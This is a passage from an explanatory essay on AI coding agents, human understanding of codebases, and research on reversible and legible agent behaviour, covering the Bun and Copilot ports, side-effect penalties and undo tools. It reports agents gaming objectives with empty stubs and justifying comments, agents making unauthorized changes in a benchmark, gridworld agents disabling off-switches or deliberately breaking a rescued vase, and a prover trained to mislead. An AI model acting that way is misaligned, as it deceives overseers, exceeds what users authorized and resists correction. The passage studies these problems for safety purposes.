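In most of these steps, the agents worked to reduce a number to zero, such as the number of errors or failing tests. This made them a kind of optimizer, and they could meet the objective in unintended ways. When Sumner told them to get everything to compile, they replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. They also began writing long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner, who was monitoring their output, told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both habits stopped within hours.

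### A port that people can recognize

In the model with 1,000 settings, an ordinary rewrite would change all 1,000 at once. Sumner avoided this by having the agents keep the old architecture and translate the code almost mechanically. He says the Rust code feels very similar to the Zig code, and that anyone who understood the old version will understand the new one.

This constraint was meant to keep the code legible, but it made the result less like good Rust. When Sumner wrote his account, about 4% of the code was in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't make all its usual checks. The team planned to rework the code gradually. As it does, the maintainers' memory of the Zig code will become less useful.

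The resemblance also hid mistakes. Sumner counted 19 known regressions, all since fixed, and most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one, a line added a file to a list and checked the result. Zig runs such a line in every version of the program, but Rust omits the equivalent line from the version that users receive. That version never added the file, so automatic page updates sometimes broke, even though the developers' test version worked. A maintainer who knew the Zig code well would probably have thought the Rust line was correct, because it looked like the one she remembered.

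Another regression came from a placeholder value that the agents never replaced, even though a comment beside it described it as temporary. The placeholder reduced the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects reached that limit.

However, the port fixed 128 bugs that Sumner could reproduce in the old version. After building the same project 2,000 times, the old version was using 6,745 MB of memory and the port 609 MB.

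Bun is also a weak test of Naur's prediction. The agents translated a program whose theory already existed, and the person who knew that program best helped write the guide, read much of the new code beside the old, and supervised the work. He may well be right that the code is still familiar, but he is the maintainer least likely to find it confusing.

### After the merge

Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. The programmer Simon Willison checked his own copy and found the names of 563 Rust source files in it.

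Bun's other users waited longer for a stable release, which came on 20 August after several announced dates had passed. In Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, a developer who had long supported the project called this its longest gap between releases since 2022. But the delay doesn't show that the team had lost track of its code. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports that the release also contained many new features and 1,517 more tests from the suite of Node.js, the program Bun is designed to replace.

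The pace of change since the port matters more for human understanding of the code. Piirainen counted 15,800 commits, or saved sets of changes, from Bun's AI bot in one month and 790 from Sumner. Spending one minute on each of the bot's commits would take nearly nine hours a day. At that rate, the familiar structure that the port preserved may not last long.

The bot also opens *pull requests*, which are proposed changes that others can review before they become part of the program. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, found 1,277 of them open on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July, a net increase of about 67 a day. The agents were therefore proposing changes much faster than the project was deciding on them. Open proposals don't make anybody's knowledge out of date, because they haven't changed Bun yet. Lockwood and Piirainen are both critics of the rewrite, and neither tested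 what the maintainers understand.

Users' knowledge went out of date too. エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a Japanese developer's account of upgrading two small programs, lists four things that broke. In one case, a command that used to return all the waiting data now returned only the first piece, so data arrived incomplete. The programs had few tests, so the developer mostly checked them by starting them and sending requests. All four repairs were simple, and Bun's release notes list breaking changes. New versions of software often break old code, whoever wrote them, so these failures are not evidence against the port.

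Porting has become routine for Bun. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) announced in October that Bun had a built-in checker for TypeScript code, ported from another program. The checker passed all of TypeScript's conformance tests.

### One component at a time

GitHub took longer to rewrite the software that runs its Copilot coding agent. Stephen Toub, an engineer at its parent company Microsoft, led a port from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub's *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) calls it a rewrite nobody could have afforded before agents. The port took about three and a half months, $120,000 worth of AI use and roughly three weeks of Toub's time, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026).

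The team ported one component per pull request and shipped 135 releases along the way, so the whole system never changed at once. Automated tests and human reviewers checked the 128 pull requests, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). If a release went wrong, engineers could suspect the few components that had just changed and rely on what they knew about the others. Sumner had rejected this approach for Bun because connecting old and new parts requires temporary code that someone has to remember to delete.

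Still, no human read all 800,000 lines, as Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*. Toub could not have done so alone, because in three 40-hour weeks he would have had to read nearly two lines a second and do nothing else. At 400 lines an hour (an invented but generous rate), reading everything would take 2,000 hours, or three or four people working full-time for the whole project.

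Engineer's Codex says agents are well suited to rewrites because the old program serves as a specification for testing the new one. But it adds that agents miss the old program's hidden behaviour. For example, if the old program waits before reselling seats and no test covers that delay, nothing fails when the delay disappears.

Agents writing a new program have no such specification. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a codebase that began with no human-written code. An agent even wrote the file of instructions for agents working in it. After five months it had about a million lines, and three engineers had directed the work. Microsoft, by contrast, describes agents working on .NET, a long-established programming platform. In ten months, agents opened 878 pull requests for its core code, and the project's engineers merged 535 of them.

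| Project | Code from agents | Time | Pull requests merged | Average lines per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | 1,009,000 lines added | 11 days | 1 | 1,009,000 |
| GitHub Copilot | 800,000 lines | 14.5 weeks | 128 | 6,250 |
| OpenAI | about 1 million lines | 5 months | about 1,500 | 670 |
| .NET | 95,000 lines added | 10 months | 535 | 180 |

The last column is a rough calculation, since two of the projects count lines added and the other two count lines in the finished program. Small changes are easier to review, but only if they don't arrive too fast. OpenAI's engineers each averaged 3.5 pull requests a day, or about 2,300 lines. The .NET engineers together merged fewer than two a day, and they already knew the code around each change.

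Naur's argument therefore gives most reason to worry about OpenAI's codebase, where people never had an older version to learn from. OpenAI reported that the rate of pull requests had risen over time, so the agents had not become stuck after five months, which counts against a quick collapse like the student team's. But Naur was writing about what happens to programs over many years, and none of these projects is old enough to show whether he was right about that.

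### A trial with 52 programmers

All these accounts of whole codebases are anecdotal, and most come from people with something to sell. The controlled evidence covers smaller tasks. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic asked 52 mostly junior programmers to write two features with Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. They randomly chose half to work with an AI assistant, which could see the code and write a correct solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on the ideas they had used.

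People with the assistant scored 50% on average, and those without it scored 67%, a statistically significant difference. The assistant saved about two minutes, which was not significant. The gap in scores was largest for questions about finding and fixing faults, the skill people need most when they take over from a machine.

Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who left most of the coding or debugging to it averaged less than 40%. Those who asked it conceptual questions, or had it explain the code it wrote, averaged 65% or more, close to the average of the group without AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and each pattern involved only a few people. Perhaps those who asked for explanations were already keener to learn.

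The result fits the views of Naur and Bainbridge, who both thought that people build usable knowledge by doing the work. It doesn't show how knowledge goes out of date, because the library never changed. The trial also took little more than an hour and used a chat assistant. Shen and Tamkin expected agents that do more of the work to have a larger effect, but didn't test any.

### Asking instead of remembering

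The loss of understanding may not matter if people can get an answer whenever they need one. Tests check that the program works, readable code shows how it works, and an AI can explain any part of it on request. Modern Descartes' *What's in a codebase?* (2026) compares coding agents with compilers. Compilers turn a C program into machine-level code ten times longer, and C programmers manage well without reading it.

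They can do so because a compiler follows fixed rules and the C code specifies everything the program is supposed to do. A request to an agent leaves most of the details open, and the agent fills them in. A complete set of tests would come closer to specifying the program as fully as C code does. The best example here is Bun's 1.4 million checks, which made it possible to replace all of Bun's Zig code while introducing only 19 known regressions. But the checks could not catch a mistake that nobody had written a test for, and they don't record why the program should behave the way they require.

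An AI can base its explanations on the code as it is today, whereas people forget, misremember and leave, and AWS's design documents had drifted from its code over the years. An engineer can check an AI's explanation of a function by running the function, which takes time but doesn't require her to remember the code.

Explanations of purpose are harder to check. Suppose a new engineer at the booking service asks an AI why cancelled seats stay off sale for 30 minutes. If nobody recorded the reason, the AI might reply that the delay gives customers time to change their minds. This is plausible, and running the program can't disprove it, because the delay works the same way whatever its purpose. Someone would have to remember the partner website or find a record of it to spot the mistake.

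She also has to know there is something to ask about. An engineer who has never heard of the delay won't ask about it before approving a faster way to resell seats. Before the agents translated anything, Sumner had them study how long data stays in memory, because he knew from years of bugs that this was Bun's weak point. Someone new to Bun might not have thought to ask the same agents for this.

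A second AI can do part of the checking. Bun's reviewing agents saw only the changed code, not the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. In one case they found code that compiled and looked plausible but would have released the same memory twice. But a reviewer that has only the code can't discover a purpose that isn't in it. And the empty stand-ins and long justifications stopped only after Sumner, who knew what finished code should look like, changed the reviewers' instructions.

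The reply is therefore strongest where people record reasons while they still know them. Storey recommends documenting why each change was made, and having at least one person fully understand every AI-generated change before release. Documenting the reasons takes little effort, and agents can use the records too. Requiring someone to understand every change would have ruled out the Bun port, and GitHub's would have taken far more of its engineers' time. Neither recommendation has had a controlled test. A team could start one by asking its engineers to predict the effect of a change before they run it, with and without the recorded reasons.

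### What Git can and cannot restore

Programmers keep their code in a version control system, usually Git. Each commit records exactly which lines changed, when and under whose name, with a short message. Git can show the difference between any two versions, and can undo a commit by adding another that makes the opposite changes. Of all these cases, this one has the most complete change log and the easiest reversal, at least for the text of the program.

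A complete commit log can still be too long to follow. The agents that ported Bun made 6,502 commits, with a peak of 695 in one hour, or about one every five seconds. A maintainer can see every changed line in the log, but she learns the reason for a change only if she reads a commit message or linked document that explains it. The team can go back to an earlier version, but it still won't understand the code if everyone who knew that version has left or forgotten it.

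Git also protects only committed work. About two minutes into the main translation of Bun, one agent ran a command that sets uncommitted changes aside, another ran the command that restores them, and an agent then ran a command that discards them. The agents shared the same files, so they were interfering with one another's work. Sumner banned these commands.

A change gets harder to reverse as people build on it. On 14 May, undoing Bun's port from Zig to Rust would have taken one step. By the August release, undoing it would also have removed every improvement made to the Rust version since, and someone would have had to rewrite each one in Zig.

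Data is a separate problem because it is usually kept outside Git, so reverting the code does not restore it. Suppose an agent improves the booking service by storing all times in universal time instead of local time, and converts the ten million existing bookings. A London booking for 2 p.m. in July is now stored as 1 p.m., and the new code adds the hour back for display. Two days later the team finds an unrelated fault and reverts the code. The old code treats the stored times as local, so it shows the customer 1 p.m., an hour too early.

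The team could convert the data back, but it has to act quickly because the old code is already saving new bookings in local time. The table will soon contain both kinds of booking, and nothing in a booking shows which kind it is. Restoring a backup from before the change would fix the old bookings but lose two days of new ones. For customers who have already come at the wrong time, the company can only offer compensation.

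## Training agents to avoid irreversible changes and to act understandably

Version control and backups help after an agent has made a bad change. Researchers have also tried to train agents to avoid changes that nobody can undo.

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind many traffic signal controllers. The program, called an agent, receives a number called the *reward* after each action. It learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing the actions that collect the most reward.

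Trouble comes from whatever the reward leaves out. If a robot's reward depends only on how quickly it crosses a room, and a vase stands on the shortest route, the robot will learn to walk into the vase. Its programmers could subtract points for broken vases, but they can't list everything else that might break. Researchers have therefore looked for a general penalty for side effects:

total reward = r − β × d

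Here r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the world has moved from a *baseline* state, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalized. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) argues for a penalty rather than a ban, because a robot that must never do anything irreversible can't make an omelette. With a suitable β, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking eggs, but the few seconds saved by walking through the vase don't outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

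### States that can no longer be reached

Krakovna and colleagues measure d by asking which states of the world the agent could still bring about. If the quickest way from state x to state y takes n steps, the *reachability* of y from x is

R(x; y) = γⁿ

where γ (gamma) is a discount factor no greater than 1. If there is no way to get there, R is 0. With γ = 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81. With γ = 1, the undiscounted version, every state the agent can ever reach scores 1, however long the journey.

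The simplest penalty is 1 − R(current; baseline), which grows as the baseline gets harder to return to. But once the agent has broken one vase, the baseline is out of reach and the penalty is at its maximum, so breaking another 99 costs nothing more. *Relative reachability* fixes this by looking at all states:

d = average over every state s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

Each broken vase puts more states out of reach and so raises the penalty.

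The researchers compared the two penalties in a *gridworld*, a simulated world made of squares. The agent had to push a box aside to reach its goal. The shortest route required pushing the box into a corner, where it could never be moved again, but a slightly longer route kept it movable. On a scale where 0 meant pushing the box into the corner and 1 meant the best possible behaviour, agents with the simple penalty scored 0 and agents with relative reachability scored close to 1.

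### Why the baseline matters

Two other gridworlds contain a conveyor belt. In one, the belt is carrying a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for taking the vase off. In the other, the belt is carrying sushi to a customer, and the agent only has to walk past the belt to reach its goal.

A simplified version of both can be worked out by hand. Ignore where the agent is standing, and suppose the item can be on the belt, off the belt or gone (broken or eaten). The agent can move it on or off the belt in one step, and an item left on the belt is gone after one step. With γ = 0.9, the reachabilities are:

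| From | To "on the belt" | To "off the belt" | To "gone" |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the belt | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Off the belt | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Gone | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first baseline is the starting state, in which the item is on the belt. The penalty is (1 + 0.9 + 0) / 3 = 0.63 if the item is gone, and (0.1 + 0 + 0.09) / 3 = 0.06 if the agent has taken it off the belt. The agent therefore gets a lower penalty by removing the item. This saves the item if it is a vase, but takes away the customer's dinner if it is sushi. Agents trained with relative reachability and this baseline did remove the sushi.

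The second possible baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The sushi would be gone, so the agent receives no penalty for letting the customer eat it. The vase would also be gone, so an agent that has rescued it is penalized 0.06 for every step the vase stays whole, or about 1.27 over 20 steps. If the agent puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break, its total penalty is only 0.10, and it still keeps the reward for the rescue. Krakovna and colleagues found that their agents did this, and they call the behavior *offsetting*.

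The third baseline, *stepwise inaction*, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent receives a single penalty of 0.06 for rescuing the vase and none for leaving it alone afterwards. Putting the vase back brings a penalty of about 0.57, but only if the calculation follows both choices forward in time, because the vase is still whole when the agent puts it down.

Relative reachability with the stepwise baseline did well in all three gridworlds. The undiscounted version (γ = 1) with the second baseline also did well in all three, but for a different reason. A rescued vase can go back on the belt, so the agent gets no penalty for the rescue and has nothing to offset.

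Krakovna and colleagues don't claim to have solved the problem. Their method computes how easily the agent can reach every state from every other, which is impossible outside very small worlds. Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline for judging an agent's effects. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so spilling coffee in the car looks harmless by comparison.

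### Keeping other goals achievable

The stepwise baseline comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, who proposed a different measure of change. Their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), gives the agent some extra goals and penalizes actions that change how well it could pursue them:

penalty = sum over the extra goals of |Q(action) − Q(doing nothing)|

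Q is the most reward the agent could still collect towards a goal after a given choice. The method divides the penalty by the sum of the Q values for doing nothing, multiplies the result by a weight λ, and subtracts this scaled penalty from the reward.

Suppose a factory robot has two extra goals, keeping the floor clean and making widgets. If it did nothing now, it could collect 10 points towards the first and 20 towards the second. Spilling paint would reduce these to 4 and 18, so the penalty is 6 + 2 = 8. With λ = 0.67, as in the experiments, the robot would lose 0.67 × 8 / 30 = 0.18 points of reward.

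Surprisingly, the extra goals can be random, and in one gridworld five were enough. Turner and colleagues think this works because goals tend to depend on the same things, so an agent that stays able to pursue arbitrary goals usually stays able to pursue the one its designers should have given it.

The penalty counts gains as well as losses. This looks odd until somebody wants to switch the agent off to correct its reward. A switched-off agent can't pursue any goal, so disabling the switch would greatly increase what it could achieve. A penalty on losses alone would ignore that. The researchers tested this and other choices in five gridworlds:

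| Version | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| AUP with the stepwise baseline | None |
| Counting only losses | Disabled the off-switch |
| Baseline of never having acted | Put the rescued vase back |
| Starting-state baseline | Disabled the off-switch, blocked a pallet on its way to a person |
| Relative reachability, original version | Disabled the off-switch, put the rescued vase back |
| No penalty | Cornered a crate, bumped into a person, disabled the off-switch |

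The version in the top row had a perfect model of its world. A version that learned by trial and error also disabled the switch, because it compared outcomes only one step ahead.

Gridworlds like these have a few dozen states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. It noted that both penalties needed more research to work in such worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) got AUP to work in SafeLife with a single extra goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration. The table compares AUP with the same learning method without a penalty. Side effects here are disturbances to green cells unrelated to the task.

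| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The benefit varied a lot, and with a large enough λ the agent stopped moving. The penalty shapes only what an agent learns, so the agent can still do serious damage during training.

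### Learning what can be undone

An agent can also learn from experience which actions it can take back. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained two policies together, one to do a task and one to return everything to its starting position:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The reset policy estimates how well it could get back to the start afterwards.
3. If the estimate is below a threshold, the program cancels the action and the reset policy takes over.
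4. If the reset policy then fails too many times, a person has to put things back.

In a simulated puck-pushing task, the agent needed half as many manual resets as a conventionally trained agent and eventually earned the same reward. In a simulation of running on a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many resets as the conventional agent and ended with a higher reward. Training also runs the reset policy constantly, whereas the AWS engineers had never restored their address records by hand.

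However, the agent can't recognize a dangerous state until it has been stuck in that state or a similar one. The method also treats every manual reset as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, estimate reversibility from the order of events. They define an action's degree of reversibility as the highest probability, under any policy, of returning to the state the agent was in before the action. This is hard to calculate, so they train a classifier to predict which of two shuffled observations came first. A confident prediction suggests an irreversible change. For example, the classifier can easily predict that a glass was whole before it was broken, but it can do no better than chance at predicting whether a robot was at the left or right end of a corridor first.

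They proved that the estimated chance of seeing the old state after the new one is at least half the true chance of returning, given how the agent currently behaves, so if the estimate is 5%, the true chance is at most 10%. The agent can then lose reward for actions that seem hard to reverse, or a filter can reject those actions and make it choose again. In synthetic tasks, the method eliminated side effects even when the agent had no access to the task's reward.

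The classifier can label a change irreversible merely because the agents that produced its data never reversed it. Warehouse software with data from only one spring would have records of sun cream moving towards the packing tables but not away from them, so it might classify the move as irreversible. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduce this risk by using agents that vary their behaviour. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticizes the method for comparing only events that are close together in time and for using the same threshold everywhere. It replaces the classifier with a running estimate of reversibility and adds an explicit rollback step.

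### Agents that use email and calendars

Agents built on language models also cause side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. A program compared every change they made with a list of changes the user had authorized. The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal.

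Many of these came from ambiguous requests, such as an instruction to forward a colleague's email when two emails fit the description. The benchmark counts any action taken before asking as a violation. Without the ambiguous tasks, the share of successful runs with unauthorized changes falls to 4.1%. Rates differed widely by model, from 5.5% of runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, and newer models have since come out. The benchmark also measures permission, not reversibility, so it counts a wrong calendar entry, which is easy to correct, the same as an email to the wrong customer, which is hard to correct.

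*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP's penalty to language models. Weaker models score each proposed action, and the method penalizes the action according to how far its scores differ from those of a cautious default. In a text adventure, this reduced ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% while the agent earned about as much reward as before. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead blocks tool calls that there is no known way to reverse, which improved task results in eight of 18 combinations of model and field. Both methods control an agent while it is running and leave its training unchanged.

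### The shuffled warehouse

None of these methods was designed to protect what people know about a system. In a warehouse, for example, workers may have learned the fixed places of 50,000 products. Robots might then rearrange the entire stock overnight because the software has found a slightly faster layout. The software keeps a perfect record and could put everything back.

Undiscounted relative reachability gives this rearrangement a penalty of zero, even though almost every place the workers remember is wrong in the morning. The robots can still produce every layout they could have produced before, so R is 1 in both terms of every subtraction.

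Discounting makes the penalty positive, but the penalty still doesn't track what the workers know. For example, a warehouse with three products, A, B and C, in three places has six possible layouts. One step swaps any two products. The table uses γ = 0.99, as Krakovna and colleagues did, and takes the original layout, ABC, as the baseline.

| New layout | Places workers still have right | Undiscounted penalty | Discounted penalty |
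|---|---|---|---|
| ABC (no change) | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0 |
| BAC (one swap) | 1 of 3 | 0 | 0.0050 |
| BCA (everything moved) | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0.0033 |

Changing the layout to BCA makes all the workers' knowledge of it wrong, yet it gets a smaller penalty than the single swap to BAC. BCA is two steps from the original layout, ABC, but no further than before from any other layout, so the robots lose quick access to only one. From BAC, the robots are further than before from ABC and two other layouts. The penalty measures the robots' work, which has little to do with the workers' confusion.

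The stepwise baseline penalizes each swap separately. Shuffling the stock takes two swaps and incurs a penalty of 0.0099. Shuffling it back incurs the same penalty, even though doing so makes the workers' memories correct.

AUP has a similar blind spot. Turner and colleagues proved in their 2020 paper that if an agent can get from each of two states to the other within k steps, moving between them changes what it can achieve for any goal by at most 1 − γᵏ of the maximum, where γ is the discount factor. For two swaps and the paper's γ of 0.97, the limit is about 6%. It is much higher for 50,000 products, because restoring them takes thousands of steps. AUP could therefore penalize a big shuffle heavily, but it would do so because the robots need a long time to undo it. If the agent is very patient, with γ very close to 1, the penalty shrinks towards zero.

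Turner and colleagues regard this leniency as a strength. Their agent could move crates and put them back later with little penalty. They also tested a cruder penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value, and the agent consistently earned less reward with it than with AUP. The cruder penalty is closer to a count of what the workers now have wrong, but it would keep penalizing the agent for a moved product years after everyone had learned the new place.

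None of these formulas account for whether people know what has changed. If two warehouses have the same new layout, every penalty above is the same for both, even if the workers in one have studied a list of the moves and the workers in the other have been told nothing.

A designer could treat the workers' knowledge as part of the state of the world. The undiscounted penalty would still be zero if the workers could eventually relearn the layout, but the discounted penalty would increase with the time relearning takes, so this repair could work in principle. AUP could likewise include an extra goal such as "a worker finds this product without the computer", and Turner and colleagues suggested choosing extra goals relevant to the task. In either case, the software would need to track what each worker knows, and it might as well then count their mistaken beliefs directly.

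A change can also be understandable but irreversible. An agent might explain clearly that it will delete last year's stock records, and then delete them. Reversibility and legibility therefore need separate terms.

### Counting changes people have not absorbed

One possible form is

total reward = r − β × d − μ × U

Here d is undiscounted relative reachability, which penalizes only irreversible changes. U is the number of things whose present arrangement differs from what the people responsible last learned, and μ (mu) is the daily penalty for each one. The baseline for U is people's knowledge, so U falls when they learn about a change or when the agent reverses it. Offsetting does no harm here, because putting a product back before anybody notices the move makes the workers' knowledge accurate again.

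Suppose the reward is seconds of walking saved and μ is 60 seconds a day for each product whose place is wrong on the staff's printed list. As in the clothing warehouse, moving a product 50 feet closer saves about 10.5 seconds per pick. (The time spent moving stock is left out.)

| Product | Saving per day | Days to pay back if staff renew the list nightly | Days to pay back if they renew it weekly |
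|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered 40 times a day | 420 seconds | Less than 1 | 1 |
| Ordered once a day | 10.5 seconds | About 6 | 40 |

The agent would move the popular product either way. It would move the slow seller only if the new place was likely to stay useful long enough, which depends on how quickly the staff keep up. A higher μ for essential products would protect the few places that somebody may need during a failure.

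U would be hard to measure. Software can count how many entries in a change log people have opened, but Bainbridge noticed that operators can write down numbers without taking them in. An agent trained on such a count might learn to write entries that people click through quickly. Asking staff to fill a few orders from memory would give better evidence, but it would take up their time.

U can also be low because people know little about the system. Under random stowing, for example, workers never learn where anything is, so no move makes their knowledge wrong and U is zero. An agent could keep U at zero by changing things too often for anyone to learn them. To prevent this, U would have to include important facts that nobody knows. The term is only a sketch, and an experiment would have to test whether using it leaves people better able to repair the system.

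### Motion that reveals its goal

Robotics researchers have a more developed theory of what makes an action easy to understand. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly work it out from the start of the movement.

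Their model assumes that observers expect robots to move efficiently. If a robot has gone from its start S to a point Q, the probability that it is heading for goal G is proportional to

P(G) × exp(V(S, G) − C − V(Q, G))

P(G) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, C is the cost of the path so far, and V is the lowest possible cost of getting from one point to another. The expression in brackets is minus the size of the detour the robot would have made if G were its goal, so a goal that would make the path a long detour is unlikely.

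Suppose a robot's hand starts at (0, 0), and a worker is waiting to see whether it will take the left box at (−3, 4) or the right box at (3, 4). The cost of a path is its length, and both boxes are 5 units away. The table shows two ways the hand could move its first unit towards the right box.

| First unit of movement | Detour if the goal is the right box | Detour if the goal is the left box | Probability of the right box |
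|---|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the right box | 0 | 0.82 | 69% |
| Sideways to the right | 0.47 | 1.66 | 77% |

The sideways start makes the path about 9% longer, but it gives the worker more information. To someone who already knows the robot is going for the right box, the same movement looks strange. The researchers predicted that legibility and predictability can conflict in this way, and their experiments supported the prediction.

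Exaggerating a robot's motion makes it more legible only up to a point. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) limited how far a robot could depart from the expected path. New users found the optimized motion significantly more legible within that limit, but beyond it they became confused and significantly less confident that they knew what the robot intended.

The theory fits a robot arm reaching for a box better than it fits an optimizer. A worker who sees robots carry sun cream towards the packing tables in May can guess why, but she can't infer the purpose of a layout that balances congestion across thousands of shelves, because she doesn't know what an efficient path to that goal would look like. Legible motion also helps only people who are watching, and an operator usually needs to know about a change that happened while she was asleep.

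### Solutions that a weaker model can check

A written solution stays available after the work is done, and a model can learn to make it easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with school mathematics problems. A larger language model, the *prover*, writes solutions, and a smaller one, the *verifier*, scores how likely each is to be correct. Training alternates between them:

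1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover receives a random role. In the helpful role, it earns reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns reward for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.

A solution that fits the prover's role must always earn more than one that doesn't, and among those that fit, a higher score from the verifier must earn more. One simple rule that meets both conditions is to pay 1 plus the verifier's score for a solution that fits the role, and nothing otherwise:

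| Solution | Verifier's score | Helpful prover earns | Sneaky prover earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Correct but hard to follow | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Wrong but plausible | 0.9 | 0 | 1.9 |

The helpful prover learns to write more clearly because the clearer of two correct solutions gets a higher reward. The sneaky prover gives the verifier hard-to-spot mistakes to learn from.

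When Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get the right answer, it became very accurate, but people with limited time found its solutions hard to judge. Their new method kept the solutions legible. It produced a model that was more accurate than the original but less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers, and the researchers call this loss a *legibility tax*. Readable rules for traffic signals and for Google's job scheduler sometimes avoided such a loss, but those rules replaced a controller rather than explaining a chain of reasoning.

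As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, although the small model, not people, had taken part in the training. They judged the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately, so the same procedure also produces a model that is better at misleading people.

The method needs problems with known answers. A codebase with good tests comes close, but there is no known answer to whether a new warehouse layout is wise. Kirchner and colleagues also distinguish a checkable solution from an explanation of how the model arrived at it. A maintainer might confirm that an agent's change is correct and still not learn why the agent made it.

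Easier checking frees up staff time, which was the limiting factor in the model with 1,000 settings. But if staff check twice as fast and the optimizer also makes twice as many changes, staff will know no more of the system than before.

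## Undo, change logs and approval rules for AI agents

Training can make an agent less likely to do something irreversible, but it will still sometimes make changes that someone has to undo. Most tools for undoing agents' work reuse older ideas from databases and system administration.

### Sagas and operator undo

A database can treat several changes as one *transaction*, so that either all of them take effect or none do. This protects the data, but a long transaction holds on to resources that shorter ones need. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a *saga*, and letting other work run in between. If a saga can't finish, the database runs compensating transactions to make up for the steps already completed.

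For example, a customer books a coach seat and a hotel room together. The system reserves the seat, charges her card and then finds that the hotel is full. It refunds the card and then releases the seat, in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. But while the seat was held, another customer may have seen that the coach was full and taken the train, and releasing the seat doesn't bring him back. A saga gives up exact restoration so that other people can keep working while it runs.

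Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built a tool that restores much more. It was for people who run email servers, and it works in three stages:

1. **Rewind.** The tool returns the whole system, including the operating system, to an earlier snapshot.
2. **Repair.** The operator fixes whatever caused the problem, in any way she likes.
3. **Replay.** The tool repeats everything users have done since the snapshot, this time on the repaired system.

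Restoring an ordinary backup loses all the mail that has arrived since it was made. Brown and Patterson's tool avoids this by logging and replaying what people asked the server to do, rather than what the server did. If an operator sets up a spam filter badly, the server's own records may show only that it rejected a day's messages. The tool sits in front of the server and keeps the messages themselves, so it can send them through the corrected filter. Replay can also change something a user has already seen, for example by removing a message. The tool looks for these inconsistencies and compensates for them.

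In a test with 10,000 simulated users, the tool added about half a second to the median session for reading mail. A 120 GB disk could hold about three weeks of requests. Rewinding took almost ten minutes, and replay then handled 8.8 requests a second, compared with 6.7 arriving at peak. The tool would need 23 minutes to replay half an hour of peak traffic. If requests kept arriving at the same rate, the backlog would shrink by only 2.1 a second, and the tool would take more than an hour and a half to catch up.

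Brown and Patterson had justified the idea in an earlier paper, *Rewind, Repair, Replay* (2002), with an argument close to Bainbridge's. They argued that people make most mistakes on rare and obscure problems, especially when automation has ended their daily contact with the system. An undo tool lets them try a repair and reverse it if it fails. The 2003 tests involved no operators, but Brown, Chung and colleagues (2004) evaluated the tool with human participants. They found that it made the service more dependable, but that some of the tool's behaviour needed improvement.

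### Undo for AI agents

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of language-model agents. In its travel example, separate agents book flights, hotels and trains, and the designers define a cancellation for each booking in advance. A graph records which bookings depend on which, so if a flight booking fails, the software can cancel the hotel and train bookings that depend on it. The software also writes every completed action to a permanent log.

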